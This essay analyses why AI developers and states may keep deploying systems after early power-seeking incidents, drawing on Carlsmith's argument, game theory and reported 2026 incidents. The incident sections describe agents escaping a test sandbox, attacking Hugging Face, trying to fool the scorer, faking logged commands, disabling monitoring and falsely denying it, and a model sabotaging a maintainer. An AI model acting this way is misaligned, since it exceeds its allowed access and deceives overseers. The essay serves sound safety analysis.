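# Coordination failure among AI developers and states after early power-seeking incidents

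## The argument that warnings may not stop deployment

An artificial intelligence (AI) system engages in misaligned power-seeking when it gains or keeps resources, access or influence in ways its developers did not intend. For example, it might copy itself to a computer outside the laboratory or obtain passwords that nobody gave it. Researchers who worry about such behaviour often expect it to appear first in systems weak enough for people to catch, stop and learn from. An incident here means an observed case of misaligned behaviour, in testing or in use, that people stop or survive.

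Some researchers doubt that early power-seeking incidents would stop deployment, even if most developers saw the danger. Competing companies and rival governments would have to stop together, and each would have reasons to carry on. The more hopeful view is that frontier developers, the companies and state projects able to build the most capable systems of the day, would stop training, using or releasing the class of systems involved until they had dealt with the fault.

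### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) raises this doubt about warnings as one step in a longer argument. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, released the report in April 2021 and posted it as a preprint the following year. The argument concerns what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research or military strategy. It makes and carries out plans using a model of the world that represents reasonably accurately what gaining power over people would achieve.

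The argument has six premises about the period up to 2070. Carlsmith gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold.

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
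4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause damage on the order of a trillion dollars or more (65%).
5. Some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of what humanity's future could have been worth (95%).

The product is about 5%, but it ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he tried low and high probabilities for the premises. He asks readers not to put too much weight on the figures. In a note added to the report in May 2022, he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

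Warnings matter mainly to the fourth and fifth premises. Carlsmith expects people to see "a good number of warning shots" before any failure on the trillion-dollar scale, so the fourth premise can come true only if people respond to them inadequately. This is part of why he gives the fourth premise a 35% chance of being false.

### Correction and warning shots

The report uses "correction" to mean noticing misaligned power-seeking and preventing the system from gaining or keeping the power it seeks. This can be easy, as when a laboratory notices that a system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts the system down. It can be very hard if a system has copied itself onto an unknown number of hacked computers around the world, because nobody may be able to find every copy.

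A warning shot is misaligned power-seeking that people notice and correct in a system that is relatively weak but has enough strategic awareness to seek power. Carlsmith expects such cases because weaker systems are easier to stop and worse at foreseeing that someone will stop them. Developers may also deliberately provoke the behaviour in closed test environments. Carlsmith's examples include lying to people, breaking out of a contained environment, taking resources without authorisation and tampering with the channel that delivers a system's reward. He excludes ordinary errors, such as the false statements of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. He would prefer warning shots to come early, when they are easier to control and leave more time for a response.

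Other writers use the term more broadly. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 post that favours an immediate halt to frontier development, applies it to any event that might move society to act, including someone using AI to help cause a pandemic or attack critical infrastructure. In such cases a person misuses the system, which need not seek anything for itself. The post's conclusion is still close to Carlsmith's worry: it is quite plausible that no warning shot will bring an adequate response.

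### Garfinkel's expectation and three replies

Carlsmith was answering a more optimistic view, which he quotes in a footnote from a 2020 interview with the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel. Garfinkel said that if progress is gradual and the problem is real, people ought to notice it "well before the point where it's catastrophic". Presumably, or at least hopefully, they then "won't plough ahead creating systems that keep failing in this horrible, confusing way". They would also have had plenty of warning in which to work on solutions.

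There are good reasons to expect developers and governments to respond to warnings. Carlsmith accepts that unsafe products are often useless, since a cleaning robot that killed its owners' cats would not sell. Failures are also expensive. He cites an estimate that the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft led to about $20 billion in direct costs and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. He also expects serious incidents to lead to recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements, as accidents with other technologies have.

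Still, Garfinkel's expectation depends on noticing and then stopping, and either can fail. Carlsmith gives three reasons to think warning shots may not be enough.

His first reason is that recognising a problem does not solve it. More attention may not produce a solution if the problem is difficult, and some apparent solutions only hide the fault. A developer that penalises a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that people detect, which improves its visible behaviour without changing its objective.

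Visible failures should become rarer as AI systems become more capable, whether or not alignment has improved, because more capable systems are better at working out which behaviour their developers want and which attempts at gaining power would fail. Developers could take the decline as a sign that alignment has succeeded, or decide that the earlier failures came from a lack of intelligence. Carlsmith adds that the period of open misbehaviour might be very short or might never occur. A system may need much the same understanding to recognise that power is useful as to recognise that getting caught would hurt its aims.

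The third reason, unlike the first two, depends on people knowingly taking a risk. Even when people widely accept that existing safety methods are inadequate, some may keep scaling up and deploying highly capable agents, either because they think the risk is lower than others do or because they will accept more risk for profit, power, short-term social benefit or an advantage over rivals. Carlsmith finds it plausible that at some point "basically all of the reasonably cautious and socially-responsible actors" will know that certain systems are prone to misaligned power-seeking in realistic circumstances, and that the systems will be used anyway. He compares this to climate change, which was still getting worse in 2021 even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to form a consensus in the 1980s. He allows, however, that harm from AI might be more immediate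 and easier to trace.

### Carrying on in full knowledge

People might run a power-seeking system they know to be dangerous, because it can still be excellent at its job. They would probably not run the cleaning robot, because its fault makes it bad at the job they buy it for.

Carlsmith makes the point with a thought experiment in which scientists engineer chimpanzees cleverer than humans and keep them in a laboratory, where they work in exchange for food and entertainment. The chimpanzees can design vaccines, plan election campaigns and devise military strategies, but they do not care about helping people and would take power for themselves if a good chance came up. Everyone involved might know this. Then a pandemic begins, and the chimpanzees could quickly produce a vaccine. The pressure to use them would be intense, and people who refused on principle would lose elections and fall behind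 business and military competitors who used them. Garfinkel's phrase about systems that "keep failing" fits this case poorly, because the systems that tempt people most would succeed nearly all the time.

A developer that deploys a dangerous system gains the profit or strategic advantage, while the possible harm falls on everyone, including future generations. Carlsmith grants that developers have a reason to be careful, since a large enough disaster would harm them too. But a single deployment may add only a little to the total danger. In a hypothetical case where ten developers each ran an independent 2% risk of a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 18%, even though none of them had done anything it considered reckless. Carlsmith also notes that people have knowingly risked their lives for glory, national strength and scientific discovery.

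The number of developers makes this worse. Once some developers can build APS systems, more will be able to over time unless someone works to prevent it. They will differ in how much they trust their own safety work, how much risk they tolerate and which laws apply to them. With enough developers, some will probably be incautious even if the typical one is responsible.

The third reason involves a coordination problem because incautious use by some actors puts pressure on the rest. Time spent on safety delays work on capability. A developer with a secure lead might willingly accept the delay, but one with a rival close behind may cut its testing short to stay ahead. The rival may do the same in response, and each round adds to the pressure on both to accept more risk or drop out. Carlsmith expects the less responsible actors to begin using risky systems and others to come under pressure "to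 do the same, or get left behind". If the cautious actors keep to their standards anyway, the outcome may be little better, since the most powerful systems could then become concentrated among those who care least about safety.

He does not treat any of this as inevitable. Drug companies also compete to be first to market, but they have not raced each other to the bottom on safety, possibly because regulation, legal liability and customers keep minimum standards fairly high. He thinks that whether something similar will hold for AI is an empirical question that abstract models cannot settle. In a March 2022 talk, *Video and transcript of presentation on existential risk*, Carlsmith described the stage between the first serious failures and full disempowerment as one where "we might get our act together", and said that how much one believes this may depend on one's opinion of the response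 to COVID-19.

Carlsmith returned to the subject in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), which he wrote in his own name while working at the AI company Anthropic. He thinks political will could change dramatically as direct evidence of the dangers builds up. He is comparatively hopeful that a national government could restrain the companies within its borders, though "still fairly pessimistic in a more absolute sense". He thinks restraint between countries is the harder problem.

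### The argument step by step

Carlsmith gives his third reason in a paragraph and leaves most of its parts to other chapters of the report. The reconstruction below puts them in order. The numbering and wording are not his.

1. After an incident, several actors are still able to build or run systems of the kind involved.
2. These actors read the incident differently. Some see a sign of a general danger, and others see a fault that its owner has already repaired.
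3. Halting is costly to the actor that halts, while all of them share the safety it gains.
4. Without an agreement that someone can enforce, at least one capable actor therefore continues.
5. Its continuing puts pressure on the others to continue as well.

So deployment goes on, although most of those involved recognise the danger.

The second and third steps each support the fourth independently. Even if every developer drew the same alarming lesson from an incident, halting would still be expensive, and one of them might hope to profit while the rest held back. Even if halting cost very little, a developer that thought the danger imaginary would have no reason to halt. Anyone who expects incidents to bring restraint therefore has to explain both how the parties would come to agree about what happened and why each of them would act on it.

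The two routes also lead to different problems. In a collective-action problem, each party acts on its own incentives and all of them end up with a result they like less than one they could have reached together. This describes developers who share a fear of the risk and cannot stop, but not a developer who has no such fear. Carlsmith points out in the 2026 essay that an actor who doesn't believe in the risk may rush ahead whatever the others do, and may not want a deal under which everyone slows down. An offer of mutual restraint could therefore satisfy the first group without persuading such an actor. The incidents of 2026 give some evidence about how developers divide between these two groups.

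If failures are as horrible and confusing as Garfinkel expects, few people will be able to explain them away, which weakens the second step of the argument. The third step is also weaker, because a system that keeps failing is worth little to its owner, who therefore loses less by halting it. Garfinkel's case is strongest when the misbehaviour is crude, repeated and public, and weaker when a useful system misbehaved once, in a test, and has behaved well since.

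The fourth step includes an exception, since an enforceable agreement or a government with authority over every capable developer would block it. The fifth holds to varying degrees, because a developer with a long lead, or with customers who prize safety, can withstand more pressure than one struggling to keep up. A few developers might leave the race. Deployment would then continue with fewer participants, and Carlsmith observes that those who stayed would still pose the risk that the others left to avoid.

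Even if all five steps hold, they show only that deployment continues. Catastrophe also requires the growth in power-seeking described in Carlsmith's fifth premise, which he thought somewhat less likely than not. When capabilities improve quickly, people have less time to negotiate between the first incidents and the arrival of much more dangerous systems. But Carlsmith denies that the danger depends on a sudden leap in capabilities, and the five steps don't require one.

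### Other ways correction can fail

Deployment after a warning can end badly for reasons that have little to do with coordination. One is that there may be no technical fix. Developers could all agree to stop, keep to that agreement for years and still not discover how to train a system that reliably avoids seeking power.

Misbehaviour can also go undetected. If a system conceals what it is doing, or waits until an attempt to gain power is likely to work, developers have no incident to disagree or bargain about. Better monitoring would help, but a treaty would help only if it funded monitoring. In other cases, people detect the behaviour, agree on what to do and act at once, but the AI system still defeats them. For example, everyone may want to remove a system that has copied itself onto unknown computers, but nobody can.

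In a pure coordination failure, the evidence is public and each developer could switch off its own system immediately. Each leaves its system running because switching it off would not stop other developers from running theirs.

Real cases are likely to involve both technical and coordination failures. Carlsmith discusses what researchers call an alignment tax, the extra cost or lost capability that comes with building a system more safely. Where the tax is high, a cautious developer that adopts the safer method falls behind, so a technical shortcoming becomes a reason not to coordinate. Research that lowered the tax would make a halt or a common standard easier to accept, but developers who race one another leave less time for that research. If they keep scaling up after an incident, they may eventually run a system that none of them can switch off, and by then an agreement would come too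 late.

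## Disagreement about what an incident shows

The hope that an incident will lead to a halt assumes that developers and governments draw roughly the same lesson from it. They may agree about everything an AI system did and still disagree about five questions:

- Did the system pursue an aim of its own, or did it persist too long at the task it had?
- Did the test setting produce the behaviour?
- Does the fault lie with one company, or with training methods that all frontier developers use?
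- Does the repair remove the cause, or only the behaviour that people noticed?
- How much more damage would a more capable system have done?

Someone can give a reassuring answer to one question about an incident and a worrying answer to another. For example, they might think that the system only tried too hard at its task, but still expect every other company's systems to do the same.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

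In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public, and the other was an unusually persistent research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Both worked as agents, which can run programs and take long series of actions without a person directing each one. In the benchmark, ExploitGym, an agent must use a known weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string of characters. OpenAI turned off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking so that it could measure the most they could do. It ran the models in environments that it meant to isolate from the internet and from one another.

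The isolation failed. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI with a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that the agents obtained Hugging Face's internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, contacted Hugging Face the next day and told the public on 21 July.

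OpenAI and METR published reports on 26 August that agree about most of the events but differ over what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. OpenAI wrote that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks online. METR found that the agents had worked out how to produce the right string for any task within hours of setting up the message board. They held back from using these strings because they mistakenly expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. According to METR, most agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. METR had an AI system classify 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60 mainly wanted to learn about the scorer, and about 30 mainly wanted solutions or the records of other agents. METR did not have time to check the classification carefully.

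The two accounts also give different impressions of how far the agents got in falsifying records. OpenAI stated that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it reviewed, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. These statements may concern different logs, and the cases METR found were small, obvious trials of the technique. But spending days on ways to deceive the examiner sounds much worse than stealing an answer sheet, which is a familiar kind of cheating. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger Zvi (2026) was astonished by METR's report but thought OpenAI's lacked self-reflection and mostly confirmed what people already knew.

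### An aim of its own or too much persistence

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence, told Fortune (2026) that the AI had never deviated from the goal OpenAI set, but had pursued it in an unexpected way. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack against it, took a similar view. He told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

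OpenAI has good evidence for this reading. Across many attempts, no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. We might expect an agent with hidden aims to look for opportunities during easy tasks too, but these agents mostly misbehaved when they were stuck.

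Persistence at a task doesn't explain everything METR saw. Agents shared discoveries that did nothing for their own scores, and some broke their own runs so that others could learn from the result. Those that broke their runs often had little to lose, because the agents recruiting them looked for ones that had nearly used up their budgets or expected the scorer to disqualify them. OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an official tool and thinks the habit spread from there. A trained habit of cooperation could therefore account for much of the behaviour, but it is a different problem from excessive persistence and would need a different fix.

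The agents' written reasoning shows that they often recognised the attack as outside their assignment. One observed that its task was impossible and that its peers were taking part, and concluded that it should continue. Another refused to join. METR scanned the transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" is a fair word if it means behaviour far beyond what OpenAI intended, but not if it means that the model developed malicious goals of its own. The first sense is enough for the incident to count as misaligned power-seeking, since the agents gained access that OpenAI had not meant them to have. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Hugging Face Incident* goes further. It grants that the AI was in some sense doing what OpenAI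 had told it to do, but says that people who therefore deny it was a misaligned AI going rogue are missing the point.

OpenAI faced the same question in October. According to ABC News, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the company described two recent cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence, where an agent removes whatever keeps it from finishing a task. But one of the agents then falsely denied what it had done, which is harder to explain as over-persistence, and OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation.

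### Whether the test produced the behaviour

OpenAI attributed the July incident to an "outlier scenario" in which impossible tasks, long runs and messages from other agents happened to coincide. METR agreed that the benchmark had contributed. The benchmark's designers estimate that an agent cannot break into 30–40% of the target programs through the weakness it has to use, and an agent with an impossible task will search widely for ways to cheat. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments with the instructions and software that surround its models in ordinary products, the tendency to break into systems outside the task fell more than a hundredfold.

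The best evidence against the outlier reading also comes from OpenAI. On 8 May, more than two months before the attack, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using linked documents, but it could not open them. It tried to break through the software that controlled its access to outside files. Four days later, an agent that lacked a protein database left a note asking other agents to upload it, and by the following day others had found such notes and begun leaving their own. Neither task was about hacking. In another training task, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the site offered no way to set it. The agent took administrator control of its machine and used it to change the time, and the training process rewarded it.

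OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common over the course of a training run that helped produce the research model. The model had therefore already learned the habit on office work before the hacking benchmark brought it out. Impossible tasks also arise outside badly designed tests, since links break and files go missing in any workplace. OpenAI concedes that it cannot easily make sure every problem in its training runs has a proper solution.

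The hundredfold reduction is evidence that the setting mattered, but it is less reassuring when many agents are running. If an agent misbehaved in one run out of 50, a hundredfold reduction would leave one in 5,000. A company that ran a million such agents once each could still expect about 200 cases.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was running a cybersecurity test when Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), by the institute, reports that in replays of the scenario the model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person. This counts against the natural explanation that the model took the project for part of the exercise. When asked separately, the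 model often said that attacking would be harmful. The institute said that no harm had resulted. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), by Anthropic, notes that the test ran with internet access on and cyber safeguards off, but still calls the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

### One company's failure or a general one

Several commentators thought the Hugging Face attack revealed more about OpenAI's engineering than about AI. The computer scientist Cal Newport wrote that ExploitGym exists to make systems break into servers, so the attack revealed no surprising new capability, and that the real issue was OpenAI's sloppiness. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, said in interview remarks published by the AI Now Institute that very basic engineering practices could have prevented the incident.

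Vivek Haldar gives the strongest version of this view in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, because he wrote after both reports had appeared and accepts their account of the facts. He argues that agents should never be able to alter the record of their own actions, just as the subject of an audit should not control the audit log. He also argues that ordinary network monitoring should have raised the alarm. In his view, a model can affect the world only through the tools its developer connects to it, so he would closely examine those tools and their controls before considering alignment as an explanation.

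OpenAI's timeline supports him. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using an internal service as a message board, and the on-call responders advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July the company found that agents had gained administrator control of that service. It made repairs and resumed hacking tests two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure to notice and act on several warnings. OpenAI believes its present monitoring system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

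Better engineering would probably have prevented the attack. Weak engineering explains how the agents got out, but not why so many of them tried. A company with excellent network controls could train agents with the same tendency and not find out until it connected them to an important system.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called it a mistake to dismiss the attack as one company's failure and wanted every frontier developer to act as if it had happened to them (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He noted that similar but less severe incidents had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic. The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. OpenAI wrote that reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task as intended, occurs in all current frontier language models.

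Still, a shared tendency to cheat doesn't show that every company's agents would cooperate in large numbers to attack a third party. The research model's training had overlapped with the period when agents could reach the earlier message board, and this overlap may have been unique to OpenAI. METR could not settle the matter because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the questions of how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern.

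### Repairs and forecasts

OpenAI shut down the research model and its derivatives, cut its test environments off from the internet and extended automated monitoring of its models' written reasoning. These measures limit what an agent can do and how long it can go unnoticed, but they do not change what it tends to do when it is stuck. To change that tendency, OpenAI plans to reward aligned behaviour more consistently in training and to step in when misbehaviour passes set thresholds.

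Outsiders cannot easily judge whether this will remove the cause. METR's agreement did not cover the repairs, and OpenAI had restricted access to the research model, so the investigators could not run it again. OpenAI's history gives some reason for doubt. The company says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, yet cheating rose during the training runs that led to the incident, and OpenAI discovered this only when it checked later. Carlsmith's concern about penalising only the lies that people detect also applies here.

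A successful repair and a superficial one can look alike. When the UK institute replayed its test with Anthropic's newer models, they attacked less often than Mythos 5 but said more often that they were being tested. An optimist can take the lower attack rate as progress, while a sceptic can suspect that some of the drop comes from models recognising the test and would not carry over to real use.

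Forecasts of what a stronger system would do are even more open to dispute. Amodei accepts that the July attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but he fears that a group of more capable agents with the same faults could, within 6 to 12 months, take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The attack's limits allow a less alarming forecast. METR found that the agents worked hard to fool automated checks but rarely tried to deceive people, and that they never found a general way past the scorer. FAI's *On the Loose* (2026), a commentary from an American think tank, calls the incident an early case of AI that has "gone rogue", but notes that the models themselves kept running on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI could therefore switch them off once it understood what was happening.

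Both forecasts are consistent with the record, because they differ over whether safeguards will improve as quickly as the agents do. METR's agreement also did not cover whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, so its investigation gives little help in choosing between the forecasts.

### Late disclosure

People can only weigh incidents they know about. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not find out until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

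That delay covered the weeks when people were deciding how to interpret the Hugging Face attack. In July and August an outside observer could reasonably treat it as an isolated case, even though OpenAI's agents had already broken into a government system. By 16 October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026), OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June.

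Late disclosure also leaves people attached to judgments they made on thin evidence. Kate Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argued on 29 July that the real lesson was how self-serving hype steers regulators towards the wrong fixes, not that AI had gone rogue. The detailed reports came four weeks later. Commentators who have already taken a public position have some reason to fit new facts into it. Governments can have the same difficulty once they have started drafting a response based on early accounts of an incident.

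Developers sometimes fail to disclose an incident promptly because their leaders do not understand its significance, rather than because they want to conceal it. At OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response did not grasp the significance of the message board in early July, although some employees had seen agents using it in May. Either way, a rival or government deciding whether to restrict its own systems lacks the earlier cases that would have shown whether the latest one was unusual.

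### How the same evidence moves different observers

Even observers who have all the facts and reason correctly can disagree widely about an incident. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows why. Consider the hypothesis that the fault is general, meaning that the training methods frontier developers share tend to produce it. An observer takes the odds they gave this hypothesis before the incident and multiplies them by how many times more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Observers who started with very different odds can therefore still disagree after seeing the same evidence.

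Suppose two observers both start with a 10% probability that the fault is general, which is odds of 1 to 9. They agree that if the fault is general, there was a 40% chance of an incident like this one during the year. The first observer thinks careless testing at a single company would have had a 20% chance of producing such an incident. This makes the incident twice as likely if the fault is general, so the first observer's odds rise to 2 to 9, or a probability of about 18%. The second observer thinks careless testing would have had only a 4% chance of producing one. This makes the incident ten times as likely if the fault is general, so the second observer's odds rise to 10 to 9, or about 53%.

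An observer who starts at 1% has odds of 1 to 99. Even on the second reading, the odds rise only to 10 to 99, or about 9%.

| Probability before the incident | Evidence twice as likely if the fault is general | Evidence ten times as likely if the fault is general |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 53% |
| 1% | 2% | 9% |

Much of the argument about ExploitGym's impossible tasks is over the 20% and the 4%. The more fully a bad test explains the attack, the less people can learn from it about AI systems elsewhere. Other disagreements come from what people believed before July, and no investigation of a single incident can resolve them.

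More incidents would bring the observers closer to agreement, but perhaps slowly. Someone who starts at 1% and finds each incident twice as likely if the general hypothesis is true as if it is false needs seven independent incidents to pass 50%. OpenAI's 19 published cases are unlikely to count as 19 independent pieces of evidence, since most come from the same company and the same two months and may share a cause. An Anthropic model's misbehavior in a British government test is more informative because it involved a different developer and a different test.

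The same reasoning applies to repairs. If a repair would stop the visible misbehaviour whether or not it removed the cause, good behaviour afterwards is very weak evidence that the cause is gone. Good behaviour in unfamiliar situations, which the repair was not designed for, would be stronger evidence.

### Commercial and political interests

The people best placed to interpret an incident usually stand to gain or lose from the interpretation. OpenAI has an interest in seeing the incident as an outlier, which would leave its products and plans largely intact. Khlaaf thinks the company also benefits from the more alarming interpretation, that the models had their own intent, because it removes some of the blame from OpenAI's engineering and makes its products look extremely powerful.

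Amodei also has conflicting interests. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and presents itself as the more careful company, so an incident at OpenAI helps it, and common rules might hold back competitors that care less about safety. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of hype and of trying to capture its regulators. But if the fault is general, Anthropic's models have it too, and slower progress would cost the company money.

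Other companies saw the incident as support for what they were already selling. Platformer reported that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, launched an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations to develop open security tools. The alliance grew out of frustration that Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's models to defend itself and had to turn to Chinese ones. On that view, the incident is a reason to make AI more widely available, whereas those who fear a general fault might conclude that fewer people should run such systems.

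Politicians face similar temptations. A government that wants its companies to stay ahead of a foreign rival has reason to blame an incident on one firm's carelessness, because it can punish that firm without slowing the others. Legislators who already wanted strict AI laws have reason to say that other developers' systems have the same fault. Amodei seems to have politicians worried about foreign rivals in mind when he promises that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice the United States' lead.

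Independent investigators also face some of these pressures. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in computing credits for its analysis. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, asked METR to examine whether the benchmark had contributed, and could remove non-public information from the text. METR disclosed that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had influenced its judgment while drafting and editing, though it stood by its conclusions. These pressures favour a gentler report, but an organisation that exists to study dangerous behaviour in AI also benefits when the public takes such behaviour seriously.

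What interested parties say is still worth considering, but what they admit against their own interest deserves more weight. OpenAI would probably have called the incident an outlier whether or not it was one, so the label is weak evidence. It had no such incentive to publish the finding that cheating had risen during training, or that agents had begun leaving one another messages during routine tasks in May. For the same reason, Amodei's admission that Anthropic had seen similar incidents deserves more weight than his criticism of a rival would.

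### Shlegeris's escape argument

Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, anticipated much of this dispute in a 2024 post, *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?* In his scenario, a company's AI systems can do almost all intellectual work and are mostly used for the company's own research. Its security staff catch one of them deliberately trying to escape. Shlegeris expected people who already feared an AI takeover to be horrified, but he expected many others to explain the attempt away, since AI systems often do strange things for reasons nobody fully understands. With competitors close behind and so much valuable work at stake, the company might well keep the system running.

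The events of 2026 partly support his view. In May, OpenAI's staff saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. They linked the board to a hacking test in June and found an administrator-level break-in on 5 July. They repaired the damage and restarted the tests. Nobody seems to have treated these discoveries as a reason to withdraw the research model.

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives by 25 July. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reported in late August that the company had also slowed its frontier development. Catching AI systems misbehaving can evidently persuade a developer to give up a particular model and accept some delay.

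But OpenAI gave up a prototype it had never meant to sell. GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, stayed on the market with its usual safeguards. Shlegeris was asking whether a company would switch off the systems that do most of its work, and no developer faced that choice in July. OpenAI also took its strongest measures only after its agents had harmed another company and that company had disclosed the intrusion. By then the evidence was more serious and OpenAI was under public scrutiny, so its response does not show what it would have done if the same agents had been caught before they reached anyone else.

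## Why developers who fear the same danger may still continue

Developers could agree about every detail of the July attack, draw the same alarming lesson from it and still keep running their systems. There are three common explanations. A disaster might mostly harm other people. Each developer might gain by continuing, regardless of what its rivals did. Or each might be willing to stop only if it could count on the others to stop too. People often describe all three situations as a race, although a remedy that works in one can be useless in another.

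### Three structures and their remedies

A company's dealings with its customers can impose costs on other people, which economists call negative externalities. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written at OpenAI, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) expected AI companies to spend too little on preventing such harms. Future generations, for example, cannot sue a company or stop buying its products. A very large disaster might also cost more than the company could pay. The company would then have little financial reason to try harder to prevent a disaster a thousand times worse than one that would bankrupt it.

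An agreement among developers does not solve this problem, because they may be willing to take the risk. Even a company with no competitors might take it. The remedy is to make the company bear more of the cost, through liability law, taxes or fines, or to ban the activity.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by continuing, whether or not the other halts, yet both would rather halt together than continue together. The forum essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* rejects this description of AI but says it underlies the familiar argument that "if we don't build it, then they will". Reassurance does not help in a true prisoner's dilemma, because a developer that knew its rival had halted would still gain by continuing. The remedy has to change what each party gains or loses. An enforceable penalty could do this, as could the prospect of retaliation if the parties expect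 to deal with each other for years.

An assurance problem, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma, is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma. Each party does best to halt if the other halts and to continue if the other continues. The parties can reach the better outcome without punishing anyone, but each needs good evidence that the other will stop, such as an inspection or a commitment that the other would be worse off breaking. Askell and colleagues point out that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but the reverse is not true.

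Two thought experiments help distinguish these structures. In the first, a single company owns every frontier laboratory and understands the danger. If it would still continue, competition is not the main problem. If it would halt, the second thought experiment applies, in which the laboratories are separate and one of them knows that all the others have halted. If that laboratory would still continue, it is in a prisoner's dilemma, and if it would halt, it is in an assurance problem.

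The reason developers continue may differ from one decision to another. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of scenarios for testing how language models handle strategic choices, treats races to build more capable systems as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts.

### Two developers and one danger

A small example shows how the same two developers can move from one structure to another as their estimate of the danger changes. Developers A and B each decide whether to halt or continue. Each one that continues causes a disaster with probability r, independently of the other. If no disaster occurs, they value the outcomes as follows.

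| | B halts | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A halts | 6 each | A gets 0, B gets 10 |
| A continues | A gets 10, B gets 0 | 5 each |

A disaster gives each developer −10, whoever caused it. The example leaves out harm to anyone else, so it isolates the effect of competition.

Suppose A expects B to halt. A gets 6 by halting too. If A continues, it gets 10 with probability 1 − r and −10 with probability r, which averages 10 − 20r. This is more than 6 when r is below 0.2.

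Now suppose A expects B to continue. If A halts, it gets 0 unless B causes a disaster, so its average payoff is −10r. If A also continues, they avoid a disaster with probability (1 − r)², so A's average payoff is 5(1 − r)² − 10[1 − (1 − r)²], or 15(1 − r)² − 10. Continuing is better when this exceeds −10r. Adding 10 to both sides and dividing by 1 − r gives 15(1 − r) > 10, which holds when r is below one third.

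| Risk r from each developer that continues | Both halt | Continue alone | Halt alone | Both continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 6 | 8 | −1 | 2.15 |
| 0.25 | 6 | 5 | −2.5 | −1.56 |
| 0.40 | 6 | 2 | −4 | −4.6 |

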